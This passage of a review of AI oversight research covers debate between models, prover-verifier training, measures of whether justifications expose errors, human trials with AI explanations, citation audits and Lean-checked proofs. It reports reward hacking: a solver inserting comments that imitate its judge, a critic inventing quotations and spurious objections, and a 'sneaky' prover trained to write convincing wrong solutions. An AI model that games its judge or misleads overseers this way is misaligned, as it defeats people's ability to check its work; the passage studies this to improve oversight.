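| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The last column shows how often, among correct verdicts, the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what the others had written. In the two pairs without a significant gain, the judge did much less of its own checking when there was a critic. The critic in those pairs was also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it could do little to help the judge.

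Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs both a critic with better judgment than the judge and a judge that tests the critic's objections. The experiment can't show how much each condition matters, because it used only five pairs and the two conditions held or failed together in each. The gain also depends on the prompt, since a simpler one reduced it from 14.0 to 7.3 points for the larger Qwen pair. A judge as weak as Gemini 3 Flash, which solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, can still benefit a lot.

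In the three pairs that gained, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Verdicts after the first critique matched those after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, so an overseer could skip the rebuttals. On the programming problems, a second consultant did not provide the same benefit as a critic.

### Training against the judge

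A judge that does well on ordinary solutions may do badly once a model has trained against it, because the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. This is called reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues measured it on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote solutions, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite voted on each one eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of votes against the solver. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

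Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy on new problems fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, the solver didn't learn to do this, and its accuracy stayed near its peak.

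Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. A solver rewarded according to the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small and based on three training runs without a critic and four with one. The stability matters more, because a developer without true answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

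In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but leave less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. They describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections.

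Instructing the critic to be honest made no difference. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded for attacking them, and by the end of training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to 50 words, the critic began inventing quotations and claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Software like the quotation tool in Khan and colleagues' debates could have caught the invented quotations with almost no effort.

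Letting the solver reply restored most of the accuracy the weakened judge had lost. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals barely helped, but their critics had not been trained to win, so there was less for a rebuttal to correct.

Debate training also needs more steps to reach its peak performance. A critic can point to a definite error in mathematics, but an objection to a judgment about a borrower's reliability may be impossible to settle.

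### People and models as judges

Human judges beat model judges in every format that Khan and colleagues tested. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues compared human and model judges on questions of fact. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten technologies. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and then lost interest. Judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

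| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, as was the loss for Gemma. Consultancy didn't help people, whose accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

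People improved most but were still far less accurate than most of the models. They started below the 50% expected from random guessing, so guessing at random the second time would have given them almost nine of the 16 points they gained. Most of the models had already learned the facts and had little room to improve.

To lower the models' accuracy before the debate, Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold a true or false general belief about each technology, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. This accuracy fell to about 50%. Debate then raised it by 7 points for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not significantly for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. The results for models are therefore more mixed than the paper's title suggests. A model that kept its false belief may also have been following its instructions, which were to adopt a perspective and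 to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. That would fit the 2024 results, where the gain shrank when the judge had the same information as the debaters. It also means a developer can't assume that debate that helps human judges will help the model that replaces them.

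Combining several judges worked better for people than for models. When groups of people voted, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. No form of voting significantly improved the models' accuracy. Discussion could even make things worse. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a copy that alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a copy that alone held the wrong one.

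No outside expert checked the statements. They test knowledge of single facts, and an overseer who has to follow a long chain of reasoning faces a different task.

### Training a prover for a weaker verifier

Developers can also train the strong model to write arguments that a weaker one can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, did this with models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems. Amit and colleagues' verifier for greatest common divisors was a handwritten program, but here the verifier is a small language model that learns its job. Each round has three steps:

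1. The verifier learns to give right solutions higher scores than wrong ones, from an equal mix of both.
2. The prover, a much larger model, practises two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the deceptive role, which the researchers call "sneaky", it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data. Both models go back to their starting weights, and the next round begins.

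The deceptive prover shows the verifier which wrong solutions it would accept. Over the rounds, the deceptive prover needed more and more training to find a convincing wrong solution, and the helpful prover solved more problems.

The researchers then gave solutions to human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. For comparison, the researchers also trained a prover for correctness alone. Its solutions became long, often solved the same problem in several ways, and were largely unintelligible late in training. The contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them. With the helpful prover, the contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those of the original model, which had solved far fewer problems. This result is encouraging because the training used no human judgments.

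Deception seems to transfer as well. The contractors found the deceptive prover's later solutions harder to judge than its earlier ones, although this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues consider potentially flawed. A developer who uses the method ends up with a model that can write subtly wrong solutions on request.

The method worked when the verifier was trained with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computation. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable, perhaps because such a small model can't check the solutions. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily. Training also requires problems with known answers, so developers can only hope that the clearer style carries over to other questions.

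### The legibility tax and the translator

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for right answers, a loss of accuracy called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts it at about 20 points in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, with an accuracy of 60% instead of 80%. An overseer who misses few errors might accept that, but it is a large loss if most answers are never checked.

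Kirchner and colleagues suggested getting around it by having one model solve the problem and another turn the solution into a readable proof. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only to get right answers, then froze it. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite each solution to convince a small verifier, without changing the final answer. A deceptive version of the translator received the true answer and had to argue for a different one.

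| System | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and convincing | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. The single model's score may exaggerate the tax, because that model had to write its proof without reasoning first. More importantly, Kim and Lee did not test whether people could judge the translations more easily. They report only that the translations became shorter and better structured.

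For each answer, the overseer needs a second model run and has to confirm that the translation ends with the solver's answer. Comparing the answers is trivial, but in this experiment "faithful" means only that they match. The translator's reasoning may differ from the solver's, so a readable translation is weak evidence of how the solver reached its answer. Someone who wants to know that still has to read the original solution.

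The translator also has to defend the solver's wrong answers, which make up 43% of its answers here. Kim and Lee note that in their formal game, the honest translator's objective is to mislead the verifier whenever the solver is wrong. Their practical reward penalises a convincing proof of a wrong answer, but it penalises an unconvincing one more. The penalty is 2 points for a below-average score and at most about 1.7 for an above-average one, with the four attempts they used per problem. The overseer therefore has to rely on the verifier, or on people who can find the flaw in a well-written proof.

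### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

A well-written justification can make a wrong answer harder to catch. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) use the term "error verifiability" for how much a justification helps a reader tell whether an answer is right. A reader's overall accuracy is a poor measure of this, because someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time.

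Their balanced score sorts answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether a judge who sees only the answer assesses it correctly. The judge then sees the justifications. The score is the average of the four groups' accuracies, so each group counts equally however small it is:

balanced score = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4,

where each v is the share of verdicts in one group that are correct once the judge has the justification.

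Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 90 of them correctly:

| Answer | Verdict without justification | Number of answers | Correct verdicts with justification | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accept | 80 | 80 | 1.00 |
| Right | Reject | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Wrong | Reject | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Wrong | Accept | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

The balanced score is 2.65 / 4, or about 0.66. A judge that accepts everything would score 0.5, as would one whose verdicts never change. The judge's overall accuracy rises from 86% to 93%, but it now accepts six of the ten wrong answers, up from four.

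Zhu and colleagues applied the score to seven models on mathematics and factual questions, with three smaller models as judges. The most accurate models tended to have the lowest scores. The researchers also followed two models through training. One, Tulu 3.1 8B, gained up to 56 percentage points in accuracy on grade-school mathematics, while its balanced score barely changed. When developers trained it to favour the preferred answer in each pair, the judges became worse at catching its errors. Among the wrong answers the judges had accepted without a justification, the share they caught when given one fell from 72% to 60%.

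Zhu and colleagues think this training makes all justifications more fluent, including those for wrong answers. Another cause may be that a stronger model's remaining errors are probably on harder questions, where any judge would struggle. The balanced score adjusts for difficulty only by whether the judge was right without the justification. Either way, an overseer can't expect a better model's mistakes to be easier to spot.

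The researchers also tested 19 students on 40 mathematics problems. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one, a difference of about four verdicts out of 152. The model judges improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the strong model's justification, but they did just as well without it, at 85.0%, if they could reason briefly before deciding.

### Information from outside the justification

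Zhu and colleagues tried to make justifications easier to check by rewriting them without changing the answers. Numbered steps, simpler language and a more formal style didn't reliably help, and all three lowered the score on grade-school mathematics. Rewording a false claim gives the reader no new reason to doubt it. Adding expressions of doubt where the model was least confident didn't help much either, because the models were often confident when they were wrong.

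Two methods did work. In the one for mathematics, a model compares the solution with several other attempts at the same problem, then rewrites the solution to mention where they disagree. This raised the balanced score by 0.02 to 0.08, mostly because judges caught more wrong answers. The other attempts provide the missing information because a calculation that is wrong in one may be right in another.

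The same method didn't reliably help with factual questions. A factual justification is a list of claims, and the model that rewrites it can't determine which of several conflicting claims is true. Zhu and colleagues therefore sent each claim to a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and marked in the text the claims it judged false or impossible to verify. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09.

An overseer can usually compare attempts, since this takes just a few extra runs of the same model. Checking facts requires an oracle that has more information than the model under review, and an overseer with access to one could ask it the original question instead. If the strongest available model wrote the answer, the overseer has to look for the missing information elsewhere, such as in a database or the documents themselves.

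## Experiments with people as checkers

In dozens of experiments where an AI advised a person who made the final decision, adding an explanation to the advice usually did not help. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their view, it matters little for a single decision whether the explanation accurately describes how the AI reached its answer.

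### The maze and the certificate

Fok and Weld use a maze as their model case. An AI says that a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and draws it. Finding a path can mean trying many dead ends, but anyone can follow the drawn line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare the path to the certificate for a "yes" answer to an NP problem, which is quick to check even when the answer was hard to find. The comparison is loose, since computers solve mazes quickly, but a person does much less work following a path than searching for one.

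This check can confirm that a path exists but can't rule one out. If the line runs through a wall, the explanation is bad, but the person would have to search the maze to find out whether another path exists. An AI that answers "there is no path" would need a different kind of evidence, such as an unbroken wall between the entrance and the exit.

Most explanations in these experiments contain nothing like a path, and typically highlight the words or facts that most influenced the AI. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, the AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. But the review ends by calling the film terrible, which a person will notice only by reading all of it. Highlighting does settle the question of where Albert Einstein was born, if the AI marks the sentence in a trusted source that names Ulm.

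Fok and Weld sorted 29 experiments from 25 papers by whether the explanation allowed verification, and by whether the person and the AI together did better than either did alone:

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Together better than either alone | Unclear | Not better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 3 | 21 |

In the three unclear cases, people with explanations did beat both, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

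### Problems with the classification

Such a perfect split calls for some caution, because Fok and Weld judged whether each explanation allowed verification after the results were public. They also say that verifiability is a matter of degree, so a borderline study could be classified either way. For example, two of the experiments used written rationales for multiple-choice questions about long texts, but the rationales are classed as verifiable only in the one that succeeded. That experiment was interactive, which may justify the different label, but a sceptic could reply that the known result influenced the label.

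The table also can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the task. The failures include predictions of stock prices, repeat offending and loan outcomes, where the available information doesn't determine what will happen. The five successes are a maze and four sets of questions with definite answers. So the table doesn't show that a better explanation would have helped in the failed cases, and Fok and Weld expect that no explanation would help with most such tasks.

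They deliberately exclude auditing and debugging. An explanation showing that a loan model uses religion would do little to help a loan officer decide whether an applicant will repay, but a regulator would want to see it.

Two of Fok and Weld's predictions go beyond the existing studies. They predict that a drawing of only 90% of the path could still help, because it saves most of the search. They also expect that if a maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest, a path to the recommended exit would be little use, but the shortest paths to all three would be enough. Even then, the person would have to trust that no shorter path to any exit exists, which is a universal claim, like the claim that an edit is minimal.

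De Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) tested something close to the first prediction in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. They asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 people to correct spelling and grammar. Each person received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions, although the effect varied with the difficulty of the task and with how much a person enjoys thinking hard. This supports the idea that an incomplete explanation can help. Fok and Weld expected it to help by saving work, whereas de Jong and colleagues left some work undone so that people would have to think.

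### Whether a check is worth the effort

A better test of the argument keeps the task the same and varies the effort of checking. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) did this with mazes in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*. Across five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The researchers measured overreliance, or agreeing with the AI when it is wrong. They assumed that people weigh the effort and reward of doing the task against those of accepting the AI's answer.

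The first study varied the difficulty of the maze, the next two varied the difficulty of the explanation, and the fourth varied the pay. All three factors affected overreliance. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was simpler than the task and when a correct answer earned more money, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, a summary from the lead researcher's university at the time. The fifth study estimated the value of different explanations by adapting a psychology method that measures how much money people would give up to avoid effort.

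Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that some earlier explanations failed because they didn't make verification easy enough. Fok and Weld ask whether an explanation allows verification, while Vasconcelos and colleagues consider how much effort it takes. They also consider motivation, since the same explanation can lead people to check an answer at one rate of pay but not at another.

At the bank, suppose that an analyst's time costs $1 a minute, 5% of the model's decisions are wrong, and each wrong decision costs $200. A check that catches every error is worth $10 per decision. Reading a file for 15 minutes costs more than that, but spending two minutes on a cited page is worthwhile if the page is enough to show whether the decision is right. However, the analyst may skip even the two-minute check, because it takes effort and the bank bears the loss from any error.

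*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) proposes that people rarely analyse each recommendation and explanation, and instead form general habits about when to follow the AI. If so, a good explanation in one case will do little for someone who has already stopped reading explanations.

### Faster decisions with more missed errors

When researchers call an explanation easier to check, they may mean that people decide faster, catch more errors or carry out more checks. Recent trials show that an explanation can make people decide faster but catch fewer errors.

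*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested coloured highlights that link facts in a model's reasoning to where they appear in the question. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers to grade-school mathematics and reading questions, with up to two minutes for each answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the highlights, and a control group saw the same reasoning without them.

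| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct verdicts when the model was right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Correct verdicts when the model was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students who saw highlights decided about 25% faster than those who didn't, but missed 45% of the errors instead of 28%. Scores varied a lot between students. If the groups were about equal in size, the six-point gain in accuracy on right answers could easily be due to chance, but the 17-point loss on wrong answers probably isn't. The highlights show that a fact in the reasoning comes from the question, but the model can still use that fact wrongly.

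Nguyen and colleagues note that models are usually right far more than half the time, and estimate that highlights would then improve people's overall accuracy. On these figures, highlights would improve it once the model is right about 75% of the time. If the model were right on 900 questions out of 1,000, students would judge about 815 answers correctly with highlights and 782 without, but they would also accept 45 wrong answers instead of 28. As in Zhu and colleagues' tests of justifications, overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a student who accepted every answer without reading it would judge 900 correctly.

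### Retrieved passages and written explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they compared three ways to support an answer. They had 162 members of the public check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third read an explanation written by a language model.

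| Support | Time per answer | Correct verdicts | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Written explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 41% |

The last column follows from the two before it, given that 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who read the explanations missed more than half of the errors. Their overall accuracy was similar because they also accepted almost every right answer. Someone who looked only at time and overall accuracy would conclude that the explanations were the best support.

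The passages were a good compromise. People who saw them caught about as many errors as those with the full article and took 13 seconds less, but they rejected more right answers. Passages can help readers spot a false answer. If the AI says that a study took place in Alberta and none of the passages mentions Alberta, the reader has reason to doubt the answer. The passages may work less well for summaries and lists, whose support can be scattered through the article. On those, people with the full article judged more accurately than people with explanations. People with passages fell in between, and were not significantly less accurate than the full-article group.

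The explanations had an unfair advantage in persuading people. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected instead. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Anyone who believed this had a sensible reason to accept the answer. The result is better evidence about one-sided arguments presented as independent checks, which are much like the consultants' arguments in the debate experiments, than about model-written explanations in general.

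Fok and Weld would also object to the scoring here. They think it is appropriate to defer to whichever party is more likely to be right. By that standard, a person who is right 60% of the time should accept the answer of an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and the person has done nothing wrong if that answer turns out to be one of the AI's rare errors. This is reasonable advice for someone making a decision, but it is less help to an overseer whose job is to find the errors.

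Explanations also helped people finish sooner in *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023), which used a game and a simulated radiology task. But the explanations did not reduce the errors caused by relying too much on the system, and sometimes increased them.

People's own ratings don't reveal the problem. In Irons and colleagues' trial, people rated the written explanations most useful, at an average of 4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for the passages and 4.1 for the full article. This makes it hard to interpret the user study in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026). Their system, BLIP, re-runs a model on parts of a document until it finds a passage that yields the same answer as the whole document, but no longer does if any single sentence is deleted. On five sets of questions,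 these passages averaged 3% to 12% of the text, and finding them cost only slightly more than answering the question.

Eight people rated these passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages that software chose by similarity of meaning. Without a passage, they typically tried about two keyword searches and skimmed more than 18 matches. BLIP probably saves reading, but Lin and colleagues did not measure whether people caught more errors. Passages reproduce wrong answers that come from misreading as reliably as they reproduce right answers, so the person still has to read them critically.

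### Formats that help people find the faulty step

People did seem to catch more errors with interactive explanations in one trial, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). With no time limit, 125 undergraduates each judged ten solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Each solution had four to seven steps, and students who thought a solution was wrong also had to name the faulty step. One group read ordinary step-by-step text. The others could move through the steps in one of three formats: text with coloured highlights, lines of simple code, or a graph with arrows showing which numbers are used in each calculation.

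| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Zhou and colleagues call the verdict scores error detection rates, but nine of every ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who marked everything as wrong would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. The share of faulty steps identified is more convincing, because students can't locate an error just by assuming there is one. That share rose by 19 percentage points with the graph. Each student saw only one correct solution, though, so the trial provides very little evidence about how often each format leads people to reject correct solutions.

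The differences in time between pairs of formats were not statistically significant. The paper reports the same test statistic for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is almost certainly a mistake for at least two of them. In the separate comparisons with plain text, which are safer to rely on, all three interactive formats significantly improved both measures of accuracy. The interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another in verdict accuracy, so the graph's lead may be due to chance.

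The interactive formats used coloured highlights, and so did Nguyen and colleagues' trial, where people missed more errors. The instructions may explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues' students had unlimited time and had to say where the error was, and they may have come to expect one after seeing several faulty solutions. Nguyen and colleagues' students had two minutes and only had to say whether the solution was right or wrong, so they may have accepted a highlighted solution because it looked careful. The interactive formats also summarised the problem and showed the solution in separate steps, and any of these features could have helped.

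### Checks that people don't carry out

A person can become more suspicious of an AI without acting on it. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits a model's answer and its source papers into separate claims. It shows which of the answer's claims are supported and which relevant claims from the papers the answer leaves out. They compared it with one that links each sentence of the answer to a source passage, as many commercial products do.

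The participants were 26 researchers and engineers from NASA, who used each interface for one task. In the first task, they edited a 300-word model-written draft that compared four papers about missions to Mars. In the second, they edited a draft that defended one of the papers against critics. With PaperTrail, their average trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale. But they kept about as much of the drafts with PaperTrail as without it. The similarity between the draft and the final text was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, where 1 means no changes.

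Time pressure is a likely reason. The researchers had about 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and more than half complained about the lack of time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". They also found PaperTrail harder to use than the simpler interface.

However, the measure counts changed words, so it misses cases where a person checks a claim, finds it sound and leaves it alone. One participant made no edits but asked the model questions to verify its answers. Nobody counted how many errors the drafts contained or how many survived, so the trial can't show that people failed to check. Participants clicked more often with PaperTrail, about 12 times compared with 8, but that difference could be chance, and some clicks may have come from confusion.

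Martin-Boyle and colleagues also left out 12 of the 38 people who finished. Some had rushed through without using the interface, some had typed gibberish, and slow responses had kept others from engaging with the information. If a participant left most of the supporting information for an article unopened, Irons and colleagues excluded that participant's verdicts on the article. They replaced anyone who did this for two or more of the three articles. These exclusions make sense for a study of how the information affects people who read it. But they remove the people who don't check, and a bank that relies on its staff to check would need to know how many don't.

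### Expertise and problems beyond the checker

Most of these trials used students or members of the public, who could have done the tasks themselves. An undergraduate can solve a grade-school mathematics problem, and anyone can read a short article about capercaillie, a kind of grouse. With full access to the article, people took only about 20 seconds longer per answer than with the written explanation. Checking would save far more time if finding an answer took days and verifying it took minutes, but none of these trials tested that.

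Expertise might change the results in either direction. Irons and colleagues expect professional data curators to be less likely to take an explanation on trust. The NASA researchers were experienced, but Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded anyone who knew the papers well, so the researchers were checking claims outside their own work. Researchers with more education were less confident in their edits when they used PaperTrail, although this is one correlation among many in a small sample.

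To count the errors people catch, researchers also have to know which answers are wrong. Irons and colleagues' model got all 15 facts right, so they had to ask it for plausible wrong answers, such as Canada instead of Scotland. An article directly contradicts an error like that. A capable model's own errors may be subtler, such as dropping a condition from a finding, and people may catch fewer of them. Nguyen and colleagues used real mistakes, but on problems with known answers.

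*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence about harder judgments. In the study, 200 people read short biographies and guessed each person's profession from a list of five, with help from a simple classifier. About half of them also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the classifier. The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed without AI. On the easiest of the 14 biographies that the classifier got wrong, about 92% chose the same profession, compared with about 47% on the hardest.

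On easy biographies, people who saw highlights accepted fewer wrong predictions. This benefit shrank as the biographies got harder and disappeared for the hardest ones. The trend was significant for how often people accepted wrong predictions, but not for how often they chose the right profession. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues conclude that such explanations help with decisions people could easily make themselves. They warn against generalising from one task and one type of explanation.

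Explanations did help with harder tasks in the maze experiments, but those tasks were hard in a different way. A bigger maze takes more work to search, while a drawn path stays easy to follow. A hard biography is no longer than an easy one, but it fits several professions, and a highlighted word doesn't tell the reader which is right. Finding a missed payment in a 400-page file is like solving a big maze, because a page number makes the answer easy to confirm. Deciding whether an applicant's job counts as steady is more like classifying a hard biography.

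An overseer who can spot every AI error still has to find the right answer when the AI is wrong. In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let anyone tell whether an answer is right. Avery, who can solve 80% of the problems alone, accepts the AI's right answers and works on the rest, and gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%, right. Blake, who can solve half of them alone, gets 55%. Someone who couldn't solve any of the problems would still catch every error but would get only 10% right.

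## Citations and machine-checked proofs in everyday use

Researchers asked the people in those trials to check answers, but people using AI search tools at home get no such instruction and seldom open a source. For *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked a source in the AI summary on about 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. At that rate, readers of these summaries will hardly ever catch a bad citation. Many searches are trivial, though, so the figure doesn't show how often people check when something is at stake.

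### Audits of AI search

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) set the pattern for later audits. Human judges read answers from four search tools and found that citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions. A language model split each answer into statements and compared them with the cited pages, and doctors independently judged a sample. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. If unsupported statements were spread evenly, only 17% of five-statement answers would be free of them. About half of the answers were, so the unsupported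 statements must cluster in certain answers. A reader who finds one bad citation therefore has good reason to check the others in that answer.

Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025) set an easier task in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search for each excerpt returned the article among the first three results. The AI tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. The error rate was 37% for Perplexity and 94% for Grok 3.

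For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries judge about 3,000 of AI assistants' answers to news questions. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, in 31% of the answers. They work for broadcasters whose reporting these assistants use, so they had a stake in the results, but they were also well placed to notice when an assistant misreported their coverage.

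These percentages can't be ranked because one counts statements, another counts queries and the third counts whole answers. The tools have also changed since 2025, and newer ones may cite better. Even a new audit would need claims that someone can judge, such as where an article appeared or whether a medical page mentions a side effect. If an assistant wrote that a borrower seems reliable and cited three pages about the borrower, two careful judges might disagree about whether the pages support that claim. None of these audits tested whether the model used the source it cited.

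### Lean code attached to a paper

Lean code published with a mathematics paper is something like a citation, in that it is meant to support the paper's claim and few readers will open it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on a construction from that manuscript.

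Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, and that none of the three withdrawn ones did. This is almost no evidence either way about whether the code protected the others, because all three withdrawals go back to a single error. About 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so an error that struck a manuscript at random would more likely than not have hit one without it.

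The better argument for the code is that Lean rejects steps that don't follow. If a proof needs a quantity to be positive and the calculation makes it negative, the formal proof of that step won't compile. OpenAI also distinguished the formalized results from the rest, warning in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release.

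This protection extends only to what the code proves. Xena counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive result that isn't the conjecture. OpenAI never said otherwise, and seems to have published while some of the formal versions were incomplete. But a reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem. *OpenAI Math Collection* makes that mistake even easier by putting a Lean badge on whole families of papers.

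Even when the code does prove the main theorem, its argument may differ from the written one. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. They found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The Lean proof is still evidence for the theorem, but not for the written argument. That argument could be flawed even if the theorem is true, and so could mislead someone who studies it to learn why the theorem holds.

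### Four questions about 17 million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern the distribution of the primes. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no readable paper. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A person who spent ten seconds on each line, eight hours a day, would need 16 years to read it.

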